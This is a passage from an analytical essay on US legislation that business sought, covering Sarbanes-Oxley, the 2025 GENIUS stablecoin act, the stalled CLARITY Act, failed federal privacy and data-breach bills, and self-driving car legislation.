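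Some Wall Street executives also called for reform. Henry Paulson, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, did so in a speech at the National Press Club in early June. Jon Corzine, who had previously led the same bank, sat on the Banking Committee as a Democratic senator from New Jersey and supported the bill. Investment banks make money by selling shares, which is hard when investors distrust the accounts. The act also applied to the banks themselves, because it covers conflicts of interest among their stock analysts. Corzine said that the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals after Enron.

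### Letters to the SEC

Congress left most of the detail to the SEC, which asked for public comments on each rule it proposed. Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jørgensen (2008) read 1,948 of the comment letters for *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. About 90 percent of those letters arrived after the act had passed.

| Who wrote | Letters | Share in favor of the rule |
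|---|---|---|
| Investor groups, mostly pension funds | 125 | 83% |
| Individuals | 240 | 79% |
| Business and other non-investor groups | 216 | 27% |
| Corporations | 629 | 9% |

Accountants, lawyers, academics and others wrote the remaining 738 letters. Eighty-one percent of the letters from corporations opposed the rule or asked for delays or exemptions. A letter counted as favorable if it supported the rule or asked for a stricter one.

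The researchers then asked whether the managers who objected were protecting their shareholders or themselves. They identified 288 public companies whose managers or directors had written against the rules and compared each with companies of similar size, industry and ratio of book value to share price. If the rules were going to cost shareholders more than they were worth, the objecting companies' shares should have done worse as the law approached. Instead, from February to July 2002, shares in companies that later objected to the disclosure rules, which include section 404, returned about 7 percentage points more than those of similar companies. The gap had not closed by the end of 2004. Returns did not differ significantly for companies that objected to the rules on auditor independence or corporate responsibility.

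Complaints about costs also concealed another reason the companies objected. The objecting companies tended to be older, more profitable and slower-growing, and their boards had less power over management, so executives had more spare cash to misuse. In the companies that opposed the disclosure rules, the top five executives owned on average 1.4 percent of the shares, so a dollar wasted on perks cost them 1.4 cents. Audit fees rose less at these companies than at others, relative to company size.

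This is good evidence that investors expected the disclosure rules to help them most at the companies whose managers most opposed the rules. It is weaker evidence that the law was good for shareholders as a whole, because it applied to every public company and left no unaffected group for comparison. Frightened investors might also have moved into older, profitable companies in 2002 without any new law. The sample is mostly large companies, and Hochberg and colleagues cite work by Chhaochharia and Grinstein that found a positive effect on large companies and a negative one on small ones.

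Few companies seem to have backed the rules to burden their rivals, since only 9 percent of corporate letters supported the rules for any reason. But at least one chief executive of a large company said he favored the act because compliance costs were disproportionately large for smaller competitors.

### Whether business carried the law

Like the banks that wanted laws against hackers, investors asked for binding duties that fell mostly on others, in this case companies and auditors. The Roundtable has a better claim to getting the law passed, because its members would have to comply with it.

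The main obstacle was a group of Senate Republicans who shared many of the accountants' and the Chamber's objections. Enzi gave the bill the support it needed to get out of committee in return for seats for accountants. The Roundtable helped the bill on the floor. Romano argues that because business was divided, Republicans had little reason to hold out for the House bill and annoy voters whose pensions had shrunk.

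The events of June make it much harder to argue that the bill would have stalled without business support. Investors had been asking for reform for months, Paulson had given his speech, and the committee had voted 17 to 4, yet the bill was still waiting for a date after the summer. A few days after WorldCom's disclosure, it had the votes. InsuranceNewsNet's *Is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Working?* describes lobbyists for accounting and business interests opposing the law until WorldCom.

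Business therefore mostly stopped resisting, but only for a time. Its lobbyists still won two changes in the conference committee that narrowed the certification requirement, though they failed to remove the longer time limit for lawsuits. Letters to the SEC show that many companies resumed their opposition once the public had lost interest. Investors had more influence at that stage than on the law's passage, since pension funds wrote in favor of strict rules and kept defending section 404 when companies attacked it.

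### The cost of section 404 and the exemptions

Romano cites an early survey indicating that the cost of being a public company doubled after the act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argued that the act's costs were fairly clear, while its supposed benefits usually amounted to restored confidence in the markets. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, John and Marano (2007) blamed the 168-word section for most of the burden on small and mid-sized companies.

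Much of the cost does not depend on a company's size. If a company worth $75 million spent $500,000 a year on section 404, that would be two-thirds of 1 percent of its value. A company worth $10 billion would have to spend about $67 million to bear the same burden. The Chamber had foreseen this problem, and regulators and Congress dealt with it in stages:

- The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's examination of controls for companies worth less than $75 million, and in 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent.
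- In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first, very detailed standard for these examinations. Auditors could now concentrate on the largest risks, combine the work with the ordinary audit and rely on tests that others had done. Most companies in an SEC survey said that the changes had cut their costs by 25 percent or more.
- In 2012 Congress gave most newly listed companies up to five years before the examination applied to them.

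Critics said the costs drove companies off the stock market. Between 2002 and 2004, 370 companies withdrew their shares from SEC registration, compared with 114 in the four years before. But the companies that went private after the act had a median value of $23 million, so most would never have needed the auditor's examination. The number of small companies going public had already dropped in 2001, and it did not recover after Congress exempted them. The companies that left also tended to have weaker accounting, so investors may have lost little when they left.

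Corporate opinion of the act was mixed but not hostile. Of about 2,900 companies that answered the SEC's survey in 2008 and 2009, 19 percent thought section 404 had been a net benefit in the latest completed year, and 20 percent thought its costs and benefits were equal. In a 2005 survey of financial executives at large companies, 83 percent agreed the act had raised investors' confidence, but only 33 percent agreed it had reduced fraud.

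### The charge of hasty lawmaking

Romano mainly objects that Congress ignored evidence. She examines four provisions: the ban on loans to executives, the requirement of fully independent audit committees, the restrictions on consulting by auditors, and certification. In her reading, existing research gave little reason to expect the first three to help investors, and two studies of an earlier certification order had reached different conclusions. An expert panel that Levitt had requested did not find that consulting had compromised audits, but the SEC under Levitt had replied that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear."

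She also shows how little Congress discussed these rules. Only 28 senators mentioned the loan ban, audit committees or certification on the floor, nearly all in lists of things they liked about the bill. Senator Charles Schumer proposed the loan ban after cloture, a few days after President Bush had urged company boards to stop making such loans, and the Senate adopted it without debate. Romano would have made such rules optional for companies. Hart (2009), in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*, similarly argued that the law answered a public demand for action in a crisis and did not rest on sound principles.

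The process was more careful than this suggests. The two main committees held 17 days of hearings, and Gramm, the bill's leading opponent, said that no one could object to the Senate hearings. Many of the ideas were years old, which Romano also criticizes. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that Congress had drafted the act unevenly and had not vetted it in the usual way, but thought the act had improved how companies were run. He attributed the intensity of the criticism partly to academics' attachment to the theory that competition between states produces good corporate law.

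John Coates, a Harvard law professor, defended the act in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007). He thought regulators had applied section 404 too aggressively at first, but he wanted the PCAOB to improve the rules rather than Congress to repeal the law. Coates (2025) told the House Financial Services Committee that he had weighed the costs and benefits of compliance systems in practice, while managing more than 25 lawyers, forensic accountants and other specialists.

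Coates and Srinivasan examined the criticism that the act had moved corporate law from the states to Washington. They found that 15 of 1,293 Delaware court decisions between 2002 and 2012 mentioned the act, and none held directors liable for breaking its standards. They called the loan ban "relatively toothless." They also pointed out that Congress had let the PCAOB relax its own rules, which it did in 2007. This kind of power limits the damage from a hurried law because a regulator can correct it without another act of Congress.

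The two sides focus partly on different parts of the act. Romano concentrates on four rules about how companies govern themselves and says little about the oversight board, while Coates treats the board and section 404 as the core of the act. They also disagree about the burden of proof. Romano thinks Congress should not impose a rule without evidence that it works. Coates and Srinivasan reply, in effect, that such evidence may be impossible to get, because the costs are easy to count but prevented frauds are not. They concluded that the accounts of public companies seemed to have improved, that research could not show how much of this was due to the act, and that its net effect on society remained unknown.

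The act's survival does not settle the matter either. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the PCAOB's basic structure and struck down only the limits on removing its directors, and Congress has left most of the act in place. But the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which nearly kept Sarbanes's bill from passing, has since protected the act from repeal. In July 2013 the House voted to forbid the PCAOB from requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, and by January 2014 the Senate had not taken up the bill.

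## An industry that needs legal recognition: the stablecoin law of 2025

Stablecoin issuers asked Congress to regulate their own business, whereas the investors who supported Sarbanes-Oxley wanted duties for other people. A stablecoin is a digital token that people can send one another online and that is meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer sells the token for a dollar and promises to buy it back for the same amount. The Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act, or GENIUS Act, requires issuers to get approval, hold safe reserves and guard against money laundering. The crypto industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and Congress passed the act in July 2025. In 2026 the industry spent even more but lost the Senate vote on a bill it wanted more than the GENIUS Act.

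### Why issuers wanted a regulator

Before the act, most issuers operated under state money transmitter laws, which also cover companies that wire money. By June 2025 the stablecoin market was worth more than $250 billion, about 99 percent of it in coins tied to the dollar, according to Paul Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*.

No federal law classified stablecoins as securities, commodities or anything else. In February 2023 the SEC warned Paxos, which issued a coin for the crypto exchange Binance, that it might sue the company for selling an unregistered security. The SEC never sued, but that same month New York's financial regulator told Paxos to stop issuing the coin. A bank or payment company that built a service on a stablecoin therefore risked having a regulator stop the coin's issuance. Large companies also couldn't be sure they could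 count the coins as cash on their balance sheets.

The SEC became much friendlier to crypto after President Trump took office in 2025. But crypto regulation can change with control of the White House (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). Only a statute could give customers confidence that a stablecoin would still be legal under the next president. Frontier AI developers have no comparable need, because businesses already buy their models without waiting for a federal license.

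Issuers also suffered from one another's failures. TerraUSD, a coin that relied on a linked token instead of cash reserves, collapsed in May 2022. In March 2023 USDC, the second-largest stablecoin, briefly fell below 90 cents after its issuer, Circle, disclosed that $3.3 billion of the reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Policy Issues for the 118th Congress* (2023) noted that such episodes had raised concerns about the wider financial system. Reserve rules could reassure customers who could not tell which coins were sound.

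### From failed bills to the Senate's first vote

The House Financial Services Committee approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023, but leading Democrats objected that it let states approve issuers without the Federal Reserve's consent, and the House never voted on it. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, was a prominent critic of the industry. He lost his seat in November 2024, when Republicans won both chambers and the presidency.

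Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the bill that became the GENIUS Act. Five Democrats supported it in committee in March 2025. One of them, Mark Warner of Virginia, said he would not have supported it without amendments that tightened the rules on money laundering, according to press reports collected by the Senate Republican Leader. Other Democrats were much less satisfied, and the Congressional Record contains a complaint that the party had offered nearly 70 amendments in committee and that Republicans had opposed every one that came to a vote.

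Hagerty needed 60 votes on the floor. Republicans held 53 seats, but Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed the bill, so he needed at least nine Democrats. On May 3, nine Democrats, four of whom had voted for the bill in committee, said they could not support it as written. They wanted stronger provisions on money laundering, foreign issuers, national security, financial safety and penalties for violations, according to Unchained's *Stablecoin Bill Stalled in Senate*.

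Trump's business interests made it harder to reach an agreement. World Liberty Financial, his crypto company, had released a stablecoin that an Emirati state-owned investment firm planned to use in a $2 billion deal with Binance. In *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*, White links this coin to growing Democratic opposition.

On May 8 the Senate rejected cloture 48 to 49, with every Democrat present voting no. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had asked to move the vote to the following Monday so negotiators could finish the text, but Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. Roll Call's *Senate stablecoin bill trips on cloture vote* (2025) reports that senators were still negotiating ten minutes before the vote. Majority Leader John Thune told the Senate that Democrats could have amended the bill on the floor if they had voted for cloture. He changed his own vote to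 no so he could bring the bill up again, according to NBC News' *Senate vote to advance crypto bill fails after bipartisan talks stall* (2025).

The negotiators finished within days. The new text restricted stablecoins issued by large companies outside finance, to address a fear that technology giants would create private currencies. It also applied federal ethics rules to temporary government employees, a category that then included Elon Musk. It did not bar the president's family business from issuing a coin. On May 19 the Senate voted 66 to 32 to advance the bill.

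The Senate passed the bill 68 to 30 on June 17, with 18 Democrats in favor. Some House members preferred parts of their own bill, the STABLE Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *GENIUS Act Passes in US Congress* (2025). But Trump urged the House on June 18 to pass the Senate's text unchanged, and the House did so on July 17, 308 to 122. He signed the act the next day.

### The duties and what issuers got for them

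The bargain is easiest to see one subject at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) and the act itself describe it:

| Subject | What issuers must do | What issuers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Hold at least $1 in cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every $1 of coins | Coins that are easier to sell, because holders come before other creditors if the issuer fails |
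| Approval | Apply to a federal or state regulator | A federal license that replaces state licenses, and automatic approval if a federal regulator takes more than 120 days |
| Legal status | Never claim government backing or deposit insurance | Certainty that the coins are neither securities nor commodities |
| Capital | Keep a financial cushion that regulators set | Exemption from bank capital standards, and a cushion no larger than the company needs to keep operating |
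| Interest | Pay none to people for holding the coins | The return on the reserves |

Issuers must also publish the contents of their reserves every month and have an accounting firm examine the report. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it, and a knowingly false certification carries the same criminal penalties as one under Sarbanes-Oxley. Issuers with more than $50 billion in coins outstanding must have an annual audit. An issuer counts as a financial institution under the money laundering laws, so it must identify customers, report suspicious transactions and be able to freeze coins when a court or agency orders it to.

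These duties are much heavier than an email marketer's under CAN-SPAM. But some also keep competitors out, the benefit Stigler expected industries to prefer. The *GENIUS Act* (2025) makes issuing a stablecoin without approval a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of $1 million. From July 2028, exchanges may not sell coins from unapproved issuers to Americans, with exceptions for some foreign coins. Companies may not treat an unapproved coin as cash in their accounts. A public company outside finance may issue coins only if the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation all agree.

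The law only partly preempts state regulation. An issuer with no more than $10 billion in coins can choose state regulation and operate nationally, provided the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. An issuer that outgrows the limit has to move to the federal system within 360 days, stop issuing new coins or get a waiver.

The ban on interest costs issuers less than it appears to. An issuer with $60 billion in coins and reserves earning 4 percent collects $2.4 billion a year and owes none of it to the people holding the coins. But the ban makes stablecoins less attractive as savings, which is why banks wanted it.

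### Banks and the interest on stablecoins

Banks use deposits to make loans. If a customer moves $1,000 from a checking account into stablecoins, the issuer may put the money into Treasury bills, and the bank has to replace it, probably at a higher cost. Banks also complain that issuers compete for the same money under lighter rules. Crypto companies answer that banks are trying to shut out a rival, since banks can pay interest on deposits. Issuers also cannot make ordinary loans, so the case for lighter rules is stronger than banks admit.

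According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Stablecoin Yield Debate* (2026), the limits on interest were "omitted, added, and then weakened" as the GENIUS Act moved through Congress. The final version forbids issuers to pay interest to a "holder" but does not define the word or mention payments by exchanges.

Most individuals hold stablecoins through an exchange, so this gap matters a great deal. Suppose the reserves behind a customer's $1,000 earn $40 a year. The issuer cannot pay the customer for holding the coins, but it might give $25 to the exchange, which could then pay the customer $20 as a reward. Circle, for example, shares the interest on its reserves with Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange. Binance instead pays rewards out of its own trading and lending business, according to a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

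Estimates of the threat to banks vary widely. Research for a Treasury advisory council described $6.6 trillion of deposits as at risk. The stablecoins in existence in March 2026 totaled $281 billion, about 4 percent of that amount. Citigroup expects stablecoins to displace between $182 billion and $908 billion of deposits by 2030. Another study estimated that bank lending could fall by between $65 billion and $1.26 trillion. The loss would be smaller if issuers kept their reserves in banks, because the money would return to the banking system, though not necessarily to the banks that had lost it.

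The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform argues that White House economists substantially understated the effect, and that their analysis fit the administration's policy too conveniently. Because the estimates differed so widely, both industries could cite supporting figures to senators.

The act also lets banks issue stablecoins through subsidiaries, hold other issuers' reserves, and create digital tokens that represent ordinary deposits. Its restriction on companies outside finance protects banks from a large retailer or social network that might otherwise take over their customers' payments. The law was therefore a bargain between two industries, and Congress left the hardest part, interest paid through exchanges, unresolved.

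### Consumer protection and the risk of a run

Critics warn that people may treat stablecoins like bank deposits, even though the government insures deposits up to a limit and does not insure stablecoins. The fixed price also gives holders a reason to rush to redeem if they suspect that an issuer has only 97 cents for each dollar of coins, because the first to redeem will get a full dollar and the last may get much less. The issuer would have to sell assets quickly, and the Federal Reserve does not lend to stablecoin issuers as it does to banks.

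A large enough run on a stablecoin could tempt the government to rescue holders, as it rescued money market funds in 2008 and 2020. If people expect a rescue, more of them will move money from insured deposits into stablecoins. Senate Democrats raised a similar concern in May 2025, when they asked for safeguards to keep a stablecoin failure from setting off a wider financial crisis.

Supporters reply that the reserves are much safer than most bank assets. Treasury bills that mature within 93 days rarely lose much value, and the act forbids issuers to pledge or lend the reserves except for a few purposes. If an issuer fails, its customers have priority over other creditors. They had no such federal protection before 2025, and no stricter bill had the votes to pass.

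That reply is weakest on bank deposits. The act lets issuers keep reserves in accounts that can far exceed the insurance limit, as Circle's did at Silicon Valley Bank, although regulators must write rules on how much an issuer may keep at one bank. The limit on capital requirements is also a real concession, since a regulator that wanted a bigger cushion for a crisis might not be able to require one.

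None of these protections has been tested yet. The act takes effect on January 18, 2027, 18 months after enactment, or 120 days after federal regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first (Fintech and Digital Assets, *The GENIUS Act of 2025*, 2025). CryptoSlate's *GENIUS Act Stablecoin Law Profile* still listed the main framework as pending in June 2026. Regulators can also give companies with pending applications up to another year. Issuers therefore got the political endorsement well before they had to meet the act's duties.

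### Election money and other reasons the act passed

Crypto companies became the largest corporate donors in the 2024 elections, mostly through Fairshake, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns). Estimates of the total depend on what they include. *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) puts the industry's spending in that cycle at $130 million. *Crypto firms have spent $189 million so far on 2026 US election* (Mahoning Matters, 2026) gives $170 million, citing Public Citizen, a consumer group that tracks corporate contributions. AI companies have since adopted a similar approach.

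Tens of millions of dollars of that money went toward defeating Brown, and many senators probably took it as a warning. But Republicans won 53 seats, so Brown would have lost the chairmanship even if Ohio had reelected him. The industry's record of backing winners is also weak evidence that its spending changes results. Davis-Diver (2026) argues in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that the industry typically supports candidates who were going to win anyway.

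Crypto super PACs spent $10 million supporting Gallego in 2024. He still helped block the bill on May 8, then voted for it in June after winning changes. The money may have made Democrats eager for a deal, but not willing to accept the first one offered.

The White House also wanted the bill, and Trump's support made it easier for Republican leaders to give it floor time and for the House to drop its own version. The Treasury had a separate reason to favor it, because reserve rules create buyers for government debt. Citigroup's forecast for the size of the stablecoin market in 2030 ranges from $500 billion to $3.7 trillion. If the market grew from $281 billion to the low end, issuers could buy at most about $220 billion more in Treasury bills. At the high end, they could buy about $3.4 trillion more, though some of that money would come from savers who already held Treasury bills through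 money market funds.

Business still has a stronger claim to credit for passing this law than for any of the other four. Companies asked for binding duties, and without their interest few members of Congress would have spent months on the subject. But issuers had also wanted a law in 2023 and did not get it. The 2024 election changed who held the White House and the Senate and how much Democrats feared the industry, so nobody can say which change mattered most.

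### The market bill that failed in 2026

The industry's larger goal was a law for the rest of the crypto market. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, would divide oversight between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of the control. The House passed a version in July 2025. Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase argued for the Senate's version in 2026 much as issuers had argued for GENIUS: "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated." Opponents thought the 600-page bill mainly protected the industry from stricter regulation.

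The unresolved dispute over interest returned in January 2026, when a Senate draft would have barred exchanges from paying customers simply for holding stablecoins, while allowing rewards for using them. Coinbase withdrew its support on January 14, partly because of this provision, and the Banking Committee postponed its vote the same day. Gallego voted for the bill the committee eventually approved, but he wanted stronger rules against officials profiting from crypto before he would support it on the floor, according to Roll Call's *Crypto bill in limbo as stakeholders ramp up recess efforts* (2026). In July, Republicans released new ethics language that covered the president, but Democrats still considered it too weak.

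On September 15, 2026, the Senate rejected cloture, 49 to 50, on the motion to take up the bill. No Democrat voted for it. Three Republicans, including Susan Collins of Maine, opposed it because they feared the bill would reduce lending by community banks, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no for procedural reasons. Even with all 53 Republicans, the bill would have needed seven Democrats to advance.

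By then, crypto companies had spent $206 million on the midterms, about 55 percent more than the $133 million Davis-Diver gives for the previous cycle, but the number of Democrats voting with them had fallen from 18 to none. This may be partly because of where the money went. When the total stood at $189 million, $56.2 million of it had gone to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026). Democrats had little reason to help companies that were funding their opponents' campaigns, especially on a bill that could benefit the president's own companies.

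The two bills also offered different bargains. GENIUS imposed clear duties on a narrow product and gave banks a ban on issuers paying interest. CLARITY covered a much larger market, and critics saw it as a way to escape a strict regulator. Banks had also learned how much one undefined word could hurt them. The first vote on GENIUS failed too, but its negotiators needed only a few more days, while CLARITY's had been trying for months and faced an election in seven weeks.

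Lummis was still promoting the bill in November. If the Senate does not advance it by January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026) reports that Joseph Chalom, chief executive of the crypto company Sharplink, expects no progress before 2028. Until a bill passes, companies outside the stablecoin business will have to rely on rules from friendly agencies, which a later administration could reverse.

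## Laws business asked for and did not get, and what the comparison shows

The CLARITY Act was defeated in September 2026, and Congress has also not passed three other laws that companies have requested for years: a national privacy law, a single rule on notifying people of data breaches, and federal rules for self-driving cars. Companies sought these laws at least as openly as marketers sought the spam law, so the failures help separate the effect of business support from the other conditions that let a bill pass.

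### A national privacy law

Large companies began asking for a federal privacy law in 2018. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect that May, and in June California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law. In September executives from Amazon, Apple, AT&T, Google and Twitter told the Senate Commerce Committee that they supported a federal law. A year later 51 chief executives asked Congress to pass one as soon as possible, in a letter published by the Business Roundtable (2019).

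The Roundtable proposed giving people rights to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold on them. In return, it wanted Congress to preempt state and local privacy laws, according to Inside Privacy. Its other main condition, quoted in a critical Bloomberg Law commentary, was that a national law "should not provide for a private right of action." Congress has argued about those two terms ever since. Most Republicans share the companies' view. Most Democrats will give up state laws only for a strong federal one, and many also want people to be able to sue.

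The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to settling both disputes. Its sponsors were Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the top Democrat and Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Roger Wicker, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would have limited companies to collecting data they reasonably needed to provide what a customer had asked for, or for other purposes it listed. It would have overridden state laws "covered by" its provisions, but it exempted a long list, including general consumer protection laws and, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner noted, data breach notification laws. People could have sued for actual damages, starting two years after the law took effect.

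The 2022 bill's limit to actual damages was a large concession to business. Illinois's law on biometric data sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation, so a company that wrongly collected face scans from 100,000 people there could owe $100 million, even if none of them had lost any money. Under the 2022 bill, they would have had to prove their losses. Their lawyers could still have recovered fees, so some class actions would probably have followed.

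The concession did not satisfy the largest business lobby. Days before the sponsors released their draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) told the committees that it wanted a national law but would "strongly oppose" one that lacked meaningful preemption or included a blanket private right of action. It argued that neither the GDPR nor any state privacy law included such a right. This was overstated, because California lets people sue over data breaches and the GDPR lets them claim compensation in court. IAPP's *US Chamber dismisses federal privacy discussion draft* (2022) reports that the Chamber then called the bill "unworkable" in a draft letter, though it backed away from asking Congress to reject it. The Chamber also complained that the bill exempted fifteen state laws from preemption and would create "a new national patchwork," according to Reason's *Trade Associations, Chamber of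 Commerce Warn of Danger in Data Privacy Bill*.

Other companies were more willing to bargain. Three technology trade groups wrote in a joint letter that they saw a path forward if Congress made the federal law the uniform standard, according to SIIA, one of the three. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, praised the bill, according to Biometric Update. Business therefore agreed that it wanted a law but disagreed about how much to concede to get one.

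The House committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022, with two California Democrats voting against it. California's governor, attorney general and new privacy agency then lobbied Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco. At the end of the summer, Pelosi said that the bill had to keep protecting Californians and leave states free to respond to new technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her statement a potential "death knell." Pelosi never brought the bill to a floor vote.

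Most of the bill's contents make Pelosi's objection hard to defend. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cites a comparison of 25 features by three advocacy groups, which found the federal bill stronger than California's law on 14, roughly equal on nine and weaker on two. The three groups favored the bill, but scholars who wanted to leave room for state laws also thought it stronger than California's. California had a better case about the future, because a state can amend its own law when technology changes, while Congress rarely returns to a subject.

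The Senate would have been a further obstacle. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, saw "major enforcement holes" in the bill and said that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer would not bring it up. The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill* (2022) also quotes Schumer's spokesman as saying that Schumer would support a bill that all four committee leaders agreed on, so Cantwell's objection was in effect a veto.

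Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers agreed on a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, in April 2024. It let people sue immediately, and it treated small businesses and state laws differently from the 2022 bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The bill exempted small businesses from its duties, but an exempt company might also fall outside its preemption clause and then have to follow every state's rules. A witness for small app developers objected to the exemption for this reason, which illustrates how much companies value preemption.

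This time Republicans blocked the bill. Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate committee, refused to support any privacy law that "empowers trial lawyers" (Axios, 2024). An aide to House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill would not reach the floor in its current form, according to the IAPP. Civil rights groups also wanted a delay, because the sponsors had removed protections against discrimination. On June 27, 2024, just before the House committee was due to debate the bill, a staff member announced that the session was canceled. Pallone blamed the Republican leadership, according to CyberScoop's *House panel abruptly cancels federal privacy bill vote*. The Chamber welcomed the cancellation as a chance to improve the clauses on preemption and lawsuits.

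Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said companies were creating a "no-win situation" by asking for preemption without accepting more protection for consumers, according to Roll Call's *Cantwell says she’ll cut path for privacy bill despite opposition* (2024). His criticism seems fair for 2024 but less so for 2022, when some companies were willing to accept stronger consumer protections in exchange for preemption and Democrats stopped the deal.

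### The privacy bill of 2026

House Republicans wrote their next bill without Democrats. The SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced in April 2026, would give business both of the terms it asked for. It includes no private right of action, and it would displace all state laws "related to" its provisions, which is broader than the "covered by" wording of the 2022 bill. People could see and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and companies would need consent to process sensitive data. Companies could collect only the data they need for the purposes they disclose, so they would set the limit themselves.

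At a House hearing in June, Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that more than 120 state and local chambers supported the bill. Pallone said the bill would void state laws on robocalls, data breaches and children's safety online, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that favors the bill's approach, acknowledged that it needs bipartisan support to become law. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists eleven Republican sponsors, no Democrats, and no action since the bill went to committee in April. Like the CLARITY Act, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would then face a Democratic majority in the Senate.

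California remains opposed to broad federal preemption, whatever else the federal rules contain. Jennifer Urban, who chairs the board of the state's privacy agency, said the agency "cannot support any law that has a broad preemption provision." According to PYMNTS, proposed changes to the federal financial privacy law could also override California rules, so the same dispute may spread to banks.

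Companies can also wait for a federal privacy law because most state privacy laws are similar. Goodloe told the House that 22 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws and that 21 of them shared the same basic structure (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*, 2026). Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center testified that the shared model came from a draft that technology companies had written in Washington State and then taken to Virginia and elsewhere (StateScoop, *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws*, 2026). A company that builds its systems for this model can follow most of the state laws at once. The Chamber's estimate that a patchwork would cost $1 trillion assumes fifty state laws, so it is a poor guide to what companies pay now. However, the states have amended their laws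 at least 30 times, and waiting will cost companies more if those laws diverge further.

### Fifty laws on data breaches

When criminals steal customer records, the company must usually tell the customers, a duty that comes almost entirely from state law. The first breach notification law, California's, took effect in July 2003. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sells personal data, disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought records on more than 160,000 people. At first it notified only Californians, because only California required notice. Officials in other states demanded letters for their residents, and most states passed their own laws within about three years. Alabama was the last, in 2018.

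Congress considered a national rule on data breach notification throughout this period. Companies liked the idea, and few members of Congress defended keeping breaches secret. The House passed a notification bill by voice vote in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. After thieves took about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013, the House tried again with two competing bills. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved one in April 2015, 29 to 20, mostly along party lines. The Financial Services Committee approved the other that December, 46 to 9. House leaders brought neither to the floor.

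Business was divided over security standards. Banks had paid to replace the stolen cards, and they wanted retailers to meet security standards like the ones banks already followed. Retailers thought those standards unsuitable for shops and complained that banks did not want to be held to the same duty to notify customers. Each industry had a committee friendly to it. The attorneys general of 47 states also urged Congress not to weaken state laws or their power to enforce them.

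By then nearly every state had a law, and companies had learned to manage the differences. A breach law requires a company to act only after a breach, unlike a law on marketing email, which applies to every message. A company can also usually notify everyone by the strictest state's deadline. In 2014, for example, Florida set a deadline of 30 days, and a company that sends all its letters within 30 days also meets the longer deadlines elsewhere. A federal rule would have saved companies some legal fees, which is a weak reason to lobby for years, while state officials would have lost a power they were using. This supports Fu and Phillips-Robins's point that Congress does best to act before state laws become entrenched.

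Privacy bills have since included a clause on the issue. The 2022 bill would have left state breach laws in place, but Pallone says the 2026 bill would void them.

### Self-driving cars

Federal safety standards for cars assume a human driver, so a company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption. The law allows each manufacturer only 2,500 exempt cars a year. The House's SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 would have raised the limit in stages to 100,000 and barred states from regulating the design, construction and performance of self-driving cars. Companies would have had to file safety assessments, a light duty compared with what they would have gained. The law firm Steptoe described the Senate's similar AV START Act as a response to fears that outdated rules would send the industry abroad.

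The House passed its bill by unanimous voice vote in September 2017, and the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Senate version a month later, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives*. According to Consumer Watchdog, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who cosponsored the Senate bill, thought the quick House vote had backfired because it alerted people who had not been paying attention, and they took their concerns to the Senate.

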